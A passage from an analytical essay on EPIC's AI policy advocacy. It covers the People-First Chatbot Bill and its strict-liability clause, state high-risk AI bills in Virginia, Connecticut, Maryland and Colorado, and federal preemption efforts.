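One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs they don't fully understand because trials show that the drugs help. If an opaque system detects cancer better than a radiologist does, banning it could lead to more deaths. Supporters of interpretable AI reply that many high-stakes decisions do not require choosing between accuracy and explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that models people can follow are often as accurate as opaque ones on data such as criminal records. With such a model, a defendant can also see that a mistaken prior conviction has raised their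 score, which cannot be learned from an average accuracy figure.

Rudin's argument is strong for decisions about bail or benefits, where the inputs are mostly short lists of facts. It is weaker for images, speech and free text, where the best systems are large neural networks that even their developers cannot fully explain. Williams counts effects on emotional well-being as consequential, so her rule could also bar a chatbot from comforting a lonely person. How far the rule reaches depends largely on the meaning of "unexplainable", which she does not define. A law that required the main reasons for each decision about a job or a loan would be defensible, but requiring a full account of how the model works, for every use that might affect someone's mood, would ban most modern AI.

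### The right to sue

Williams asks for a private right of action with statutory damages, which are set by law so that a plaintiff can win them without proving the amount of the loss. Government enforcers could also make a company delete algorithms built with unauthorised data and give up the profits. Companies could correct a violation without penalty only if they found it through their own testing.

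Business interests typically oppose private suits, according to StateScoop's *New AI scorecard can assess strength of state, federal legislation*. That same month, Vermont's governor had vetoed a strong privacy law, arguing that it would create hostility from businesses. But StateScoop noted that many privacy experts consider private suits the most effective deterrent, and the Illinois class action against HireVue lends that view some support. Legislators may therefore have to choose between a stronger law and one more likely to pass.

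### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The People-First Chatbot Bill gave legislators finished text, whereas the scorecard had left the drafting to them. Williams, by then EPIC's counsel, wrote the bill with Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), who had advised on the scorecard, and Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Privacy Daily's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With 'People-First' Model* (2025) reported the release on 9 December 2025. The provisions and quotations below come from the January 2026 version, which the groups revised in June.

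Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, deal with products that people choose to use, rather than decisions that institutions make about them. Their bill has no ban on algorithmic discrimination and no right to an explanation. Its privacy rules would forbid a provider to:

- use chat logs to select or tailor advertisements
- sell chat logs
- train models on minors' data, or on adults' data without their consent
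- profile users beyond what is necessary to fulfil a request
- keep chat logs for more than ten years, with limited exceptions

EPIC (2026) explained the advertising rule to Maryland legislators with the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot about her disordered eating and then sees an advertisement for a weight-loss drug.

Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before its first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. They could not imply that the output comes from a licensed professional or that chats are confidential. The notices would help anyone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but probably not people who become attached to it knowing that it is software. Each month, providers would have to assess their chatbots for risks to users and publish information about them, under rules written by the state's attorney general. Unlike the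 scorecard's audits, these would be self-assessments.

The groups designed the bill to withstand constitutional challenges. It would forbid certain phrases in a chatbot's output and make providers pay for injuries that the output causes, so EPIC overstated its case when it told Maryland legislators that the bill "does not restrict or regulate any content or expression". States have more freedom to restrict misleading commercial claims and to require factual notices, so the parts of the bill that do this may survive a challenge even though they regulate speech.

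### Liability without fault

Section 7 makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care in the design and distribution of the chatbot".

Suppose the chatbot on a pharmacy's website wrongly tells a woman that she can take two medicines together, and she takes them and spends a week in hospital. The developer had tested its model thoroughly, and the pharmacy had checked it again. In a negligence case, she would have to prove that one of them had been careless, and she would probably lose. Under Section 7, she would have to prove only that she was injured and that a provider caused the injury through its chatbot. She could sue both the pharmacy, which made the chatbot available, and the developer, even though she had no contract with it.

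She would claim losses such as medical bills and missed wages. The bill's statutory damages of $5,000 apply to violations of the privacy and notice rules, so they would matter only if the chatbot had also broken one of those rules, for example by posing as a licensed pharmacist. Causation would be the hardest issue. The developer might argue that she had ignored a warning or failed to mention a third medicine, and Section 7 has no rule for such cases.

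Under Section 7, the pharmacy and the developer might owe the woman damages even if they do not sell people's data or use it to target advertising. This contradicts what Winters told Bloomberg Government in *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, that companies that do neither "don't have anything to worry about".

Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. Their wording on reasonable care and contracts closely resembles the classic American rule on strict product liability, published by the American Law Institute in 1965. But that rule applies only to defective products, so the maker of a good kitchen knife is not liable when a cook cuts a finger. Section 7 does not mention defects, although a court might infer the requirement from the statement that chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability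 actions.

Industry groups criticized this clause in Illinois, where Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz had introduced it as a separate bill, H.B. 5044. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, argued that brake pads fail predictably, while a chatbot's answers depend on the user and the context. It said that negligence and fraud law already covered real wrongdoing, that the bill did not define causation, and that its definition of a chatbot might include a page of search results. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called chatbots "dynamic digital services", according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). Gong-Gershowitz replied in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats that "an AI chatbot is a product" and that manufacturers have always been held responsible for serious harm.

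Unpredictability is a weak reason to make the user bear the loss, because users can predict a chatbot's errors even less than its provider can. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* also warns that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. Such changes make it harder to identify a fixed design to judge, but the provider usually controls the updates. NetChoice's objections about causation and definitions are stronger. Requiring a defect and reducing damages when users ignore clear warnings would answer much of its criticism without making the injured woman prove carelessness.

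### Revisions, supporters and introductions

In the June 2026 revision, Winters and colleagues replaced the general reference to risks with a list of specific ones: death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use. On 9 July, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026).

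| Provision | Model bill, January 2026 | Model bill, June 2026 | House bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on keeping chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Risk assessment | Monthly | No fixed interval | Monthly |
| Publication of safety information | Monthly | At least quarterly | At least quarterly |
| Features that pose unreasonable risks to minors | No specific rule | Provider must disable them | Provider must disable them |
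| Liability despite reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The House bill also defines a chatbot more narrowly, excluding software that gives limited replies on a narrow subject. It would leave state laws in force if they protect users at least as well. If a provider failed to disable a dangerous feature for a minor and this led to death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency, statutory damages would start at $250,000. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

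Rudin endorsed the House bill, as did Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Nelson described it as built squarely on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy*, 2026). That is only partly true, because the bill omits one of the Blueprint's principles, protection against algorithmic discrimination.

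More than 70 organisations had endorsed the model chatbot bill by January 2026. EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) listed the Alliance for Secure AI among them as an AI safety group. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the bill's liability standards and protection of children. The Alliance also testified alongside EPIC for the Maryland version. Their shared work on the bill concerned consumer protection rather than loss of control over AI.

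By July 2026, legislators had introduced versions in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Representative Monique Priestley, who had spoken at the scorecard's launch, sponsored the first version, in Vermont. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *VT H0784* (2026). The Illinois House sent H.B. 5044 back to its Rules Committee in March, but legislators still heard testimony on it in May.

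Maryland held a hearing on its House version on 3 March. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists technology groups, retailers, insurers and the Motion Picture Association among the opponents. The opposition was broad partly because the bill would have covered ordinary businesses that offer chatbots. Technology companies were also promoting alternatives. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that they were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products.

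New Jersey took up the model in October 2026. Its bill, A5607, keeps the liability clause and generally limits how long chat logs can be kept to two years. An Assembly committee approved it five to one, with one abstention, on 19 October after Williams testified in favour. The bill was still before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

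## Supporting, opposing and defending state AI bills

EPIC has supported some weak state AI bills, supported others with amendments, and opposed others, sometimes taking different positions in the same month on bills with very similar wording. Bills rarely match what an advocacy group would have written. Supporting a weak bill may win people some protection now, but other states may copy its text, and opposing it may leave people with no protection.

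### From privacy laws to high-risk bills

In 2023, most state rules on automated decisions came from general privacy laws. EPIC's *The State of State AI Laws* (2023) counted ten states with AI provisions in privacy laws that passed or took effect that year. These laws typically let people opt out of profiling and required companies to assess riskier uses of personal data.

Several states also considered study groups. In its *Testimony on MA H64/S33* (2023), EPIC supported a Massachusetts commission on state agencies' use of automated decisions, calling it a "crucial first step." EPIC had spent 14 months finding out which systems the D.C. government used, so an official inventory would have been valuable.

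Connecticut also started with government use of AI. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a unanimous Senate vote for S.B. 1103, which set requirements for state agencies' automated systems. In 2024 Maroney turned to companies with S.B. 2, the model for a series of bills on "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan.

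S.B. 2 passed the Connecticut Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. A very similar Colorado bill, Senator Robert Rodriguez's S.B. 205, passed on 8 May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations". The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to adopt a risk management policy, complete yearly impact assessments, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. If a company met the act's requirements, courts would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

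EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) described "significant weaknesses" in the bill, but also "important rights and protections".

### Virginia's H.B. 2094

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado's High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act followed the same model in Virginia. On 16 February 2025 EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America told state senators that they would oppose it without eight changes. All eight relate to criteria in EPIC's scorecard:

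| Change demanded in Virginia | Related criterion in the scorecard |
|---|---|
| Prohibit AI tools that discriminate | A ban, because a duty of care is not enough |
| Remove presumptions that protect companies from liability | A ban that applies however careful the company was |
| Close loopholes in "high-risk AI system" and "substantial factor" | Coverage of systems that are not the sole or controlling factor |
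| Include people acting in a "commercial or employment context" | Coverage of decisions about jobs |
| Stop companies from refusing an appeal in a person's "best interest" | Human review on request |
| Narrow the exemptions for entire entities | Coverage of every consequential use |
| Limit what companies may withhold, even from the attorney general | Audit results sent to the enforcer; only trade secrets kept from the public |
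| Let injured consumers sue | A private right of action |

EPIC's main objection was that companies could decide for themselves that the bill did not apply to them. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) complained that the bill regulated only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" consequential decisions. That quotation omits part of the January text from the Virginia General Assembly, which also covered systems intended to "be a substantial factor in making" such decisions. EPIC's own letter had asked senators to fix the definition of "substantial factor".

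Under a Maryland bill based on Virginia's, AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision or altered the outcome. The law might therefore not have covered an employer whose manager routinely approved the software's rankings.

EPIC's evidence came from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to audit hiring software for bias. According to EPIC's *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, researchers checked 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audit reports or notices. Some of the others may not have used software the law covered, so the figure does not show how many broke it. But each employer decided whether the law applied, and outsiders had no reliable way to check that decision.

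The Virginia Senate passed H.B. 2094 by 21 votes to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the Senate's version by 52 to 46 the next day, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP, 2025). Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the bill had support from the non-profit Transparency Coalition, which considered the duties on deployers reasonable in practice, and from Verizon, which backed the amended text.

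Business groups opposed the bill because they thought it was too demanding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto, arguing that nobody had properly studied the effect on smaller businesses. In the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress warned that Virginia could go from an "AI hub" to a "ghost town".

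Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April. His *Governor's Veto* (2025) called the bill "burdensome", especially for small firms, and said existing laws already protected consumers. It did not mention the bill's loopholes. EPIC rejected the governor's reasoning, but its *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) welcomed the veto and offered to work on a better bill the next year. No better bill followed. By February 2026, Virginia legislators had put off most AI bills until 2027, according to a VPM report cited in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

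EPIC treated Colorado's S.B. 205 differently from Virginia's bill, although both relied on a duty of care, presumed that compliant companies had been careful and gave injured people no right to sue. The main difference between them was coverage. Colorado's act applied to essential government services and required public disclosures, both of which Virginia's bill omitted. It also covered any AI output that assisted a decision and was "capable of altering" the result. The difference was limited, though, because Colorado also exempted some banks and many health care providers.

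Timing probably mattered as well. The Colorado bill had already passed when EPIC commented on it, and no state yet had a broad AI law. In Virginia, EPIC could still hope to change the text or stop a weaker law from becoming the next model.

### Connecticut and Maryland

Four days after criticising Virginia's legislature, EPIC supported a new version of Connecticut's S.B. 2. The bill had at least five of the flaws EPIC had identified in its Virginia letter: a duty of care instead of a ban, protective presumptions, narrow definitions, the "best interest" exception to appeals, and no private right of action. In EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), Caitriona Fitzgerald and Kara Williams asked legislators to fix all five. They also wanted developers to report discrimination to the attorney general even when it had harmed fewer than 1,000 people.

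S.B. 2 offered people more than the Virginia bill did, including public statements about high-risk systems, explanations of adverse decisions and a right to correct personal data. S.B. 2 was also still in committee, whereas EPIC had sent the Virginia letter three days before the Senate vote. Supporting a bill while asking for amendments makes sense when there is time to amend it, but legislators may take the endorsement and ignore the requests.

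The Connecticut Senate passed a reduced version of the bill that focused mainly on transparency, but it did not become law. In 2026, Connecticut enacted a different measure that prevents employers from using their reliance on automated tools as a defence to a discrimination claim. Courts may count testing for bias in the employer's favour. The measure is close to EPIC's view that discrimination by software should be prohibited in the same way as any other discrimination, but it applies only to employment.

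Maryland had two bills on high-risk AI in 2025. EPIC (2025) noted that S.B. 936 began as a copy of Virginia's bill and told senators not to advance it without amendments proposed by its sponsor, Katie Fry Hester. Her amendments would have tightened the definitions and removed the duty of care, the presumptions and the exception to appeals. They would have let companies correct violations without penalty only in the first year, which EPIC called "a reasonable compromise". The bill also contained a limited private right of action.

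The other bill, Delegate Lily Qi's H.B. 1331, did not cover decisions about insurance or government benefits, did not define "substantial factor" and let only the attorney general enforce it. In *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, EPIC nevertheless supported the bill with ten amendments. The Maryland General Assembly's witness list shows that the AFL-CIO union federation took the same position, while retailers, carmakers and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Neither Maryland bill became law.

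Maryland legislators chose to study the subject. The House version of the study bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 956*, reserved four seats for the Maryland Technology Council and three for e-commerce companies. EPIC (2025) and eight other groups opposed the bill because it had no seats for labour, civil rights, consumer or privacy groups. Consumer Reports shared this concern but supported the bill on the condition that legislators amend it.

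The Senate added public interest seats, and the governor signed the bill in April. EPIC's *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback* (2025) credited "extensive civil society pushback" for the added seats, which is plausible because the Senate added them within weeks of the groups' letter. EPIC also warned that studies do not protect anyone from harmful systems. Its support for the Massachusetts commission was consistent with that warning, because the commission would have uncovered facts about government systems that outsiders could not easily get.

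The new seats have so far been of little use. The Maryland group held no formal meetings in its first year because legislative leaders had not appointed a chair, according to the University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026).

### Whether existing law is enough

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case against these bills. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) argued that a new law would add little for victims because Virginia already prohibits discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, whatever tool a company uses. Thierer also argued that the law would impose paperwork on every company, including those that treat people fairly.

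The costs would also fall more heavily on start-ups. Terms such as "substantial factor" are vague enough that a start-up may need to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applies to it, while large competitors already have lawyers on staff. State officials estimated that enforcement would need three more staff, at $425,475 a year, but no agency had estimated the cost to businesses. Thierer preferred to amend existing laws where they proved inadequate, or to copy Utah's "sandbox", in which companies develop AI products in partnership with the state.

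Some of R Street's claims were exaggerated. Thierer warned of a "highly politicized permitting process", but the bill relied on documentation and penalties, not permits. In a later letter, the R Street Institute (2025) raised the prospect of frivolous lawsuits, although only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Both documents compared the bill to the European Union's AI Act, but *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the similarities superficial and "hugely outweighed by differences". The technology was also not as new as R Street suggested, since employers were already using HireVue to score applicants in 2019.

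The core of the argument is stronger, and EPIC partly agrees with it. EPIC accepts that civil rights laws apply to AI, and it objects to a duty of care because those laws are stricter. The dispute is mainly about proof. An applicant rejected for a flat may not know that the landlord used software to decide, what data the software used or how it weighed them. As EPIC told Maryland senators, this makes it nearly impossible to prove that race or disability caused the rejection.

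Existing law may also leave gaps. EPIC reported that some companies argue they cannot be liable for discrimination by AI because AI has no intent. A law that clearly covers discriminatory effects would defeat that argument. Discrimination claims under Texas's 2025 AI law, however, require proof of intent.

EPIC's answer is convincing on notice and explanation, because these give people evidence they could not otherwise get. It is less convincing on risk management policies and yearly assessments, which a rejected tenant may never see. EPIC argued that meeting the bills' requirements should not protect a company from liability, describing them as important but "largely documentation obligations". These duties might still prevent harm before anyone has to sue, but legislators would need evidence that they do so at a reasonable cost.

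### Colorado's retreat

S.B. 205 was due to take effect in February 2026. Efforts to amend it stalled in the 2025 regular session, and in August Polis called a special session, partly to revisit it. EPIC (2025) described two rival bills. Rodriguez's S.B. 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act, would have reduced the law to individuals' rights to know when a company uses an algorithmic system in a consequential decision, to get an explanation and to correct inaccurate data. H.B. 25B-1008 would have replaced the law with a statement that existing discrimination law applies to AI and that businesses cannot lie to customers about using it.

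EPIC testified for the Sunshine Act and against the competing bill. Six months earlier, it had opposed a Virginia bill that imposed more duties on companies than the Sunshine Act did. But Colorado already had an AI law that its legislators might have repealed, while Virginia had no law of this kind. Colorado's legislators ultimately used S.B. 25B-004 only to delay their law until 30 June 2026.

Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. In April 2026, before the legislature acted on the replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, claiming that it violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado. The court paused enforcement because a new bill would probably replace the act, and did not rule on xAI's claims.

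The replacement, S.B. 26-189, passed in May. Rice, in *SB 189*, compared the bill with the 2024 act for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies data and AI policy. Her comparison and Arnold & Porter's account of the final law show how much Colorado removed:

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed; existing discrimination law applies |
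| Risk management policy and yearly impact assessment | Required of deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Removed |
| Notice before a consequential decision | Detailed | Kept, with less detail |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons and data used | Role of the tool; more information on request |
| Correction of inaccurate data | Yes | Kept |
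| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Private right of action | No | No |

The change to human review could matter a great deal, because such review is almost always technically feasible, but a company may argue that it costs too much.

Some of the changes favored EPIC's position. The new law removed the presumption that compliant companies had taken reasonable care, along with the duty to take it. It also covers any technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, which can include simple scoring software as well as AI. Companies cannot use contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination. But they get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

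EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticised the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" and pointed out that many likely users of automated decisions are exempt. It also noted that the new law, S.B. 26-189, may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must first write implementing rules, and has said enforcement will not begin until they are finished.

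### Federal preemption

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that Section 5 of the FTC Act, the provision EPIC had used in its complaints, may override even this reduced law. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC's theory is that liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their models' outputs in ways that could violate Section 5.

This theory is weak where a company tests its software for bias and discloses what it changed, because disclosure makes deception much harder to prove. A policy statement also cannot override a state law by itself, so the FTC would need a court to accept its reading. But the proposal shows how far the agency had moved since EPIC asked it to police biased scoring.

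Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have tried several ways to achieve it. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. EPIC opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, and hundreds of state legislators and public interest organisations. Colorado governor Jared Polis supported it, even though it threatened a law he had signed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

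President Trump tried another approach in December 2025 with an executive order criticizing state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this approach also depends on judges. The stay in the xAI case postponed an early test of it. Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

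The practical argument for preemption is that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different state laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes this, finding an emerging agreement among the laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 that could serve as a template for federal law. Definitions and rights still vary by state, so agreement on general aims does not remove every compliance problem. But a federal law could solve that problem by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed.

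### The direction of state laws

State legislatures have moved closer to EPIC's position on disclosure but further from it on most of the duties that would make companies change their systems. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for FPF, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. About 9% became law. No state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk systems in 2025, and 19 such bills never got past introduction.

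Telling people about AI became the most common safeguard in laws on particular uses of the technology. Few of those laws required impact assessments or risk management policies. Gluck and colleagues compared this approach to the "notice and choice" model in privacy law, which critics have long faulted for leaving consumers to protect themselves. A notice that a landlord uses screening software is much less useful to a tenant who cannot challenge the result and can only look for another flat.

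The trend continued in 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) reported that momentum for comprehensive laws like Colorado's had "fizzled". Legislators introduced more AI bills than ever, but the bills increasingly covered narrower subjects such as chatbots, health care and algorithmic pricing. EPIC's model chatbot bill fit this approach, although its strict liability clause was far more demanding than a disclosure rule.

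States could still regulate high-risk systems through privacy law, where most of their rules on automated decisions had begun. Gluck and colleagues found that the substantive duties states adopted in 2025 came through amendments to existing laws and related rulemaking. California's privacy regulator, for example, adopted rules that year requiring businesses to let people opt out of automated decision-making, a right that Colorado's new AI law does not provide.
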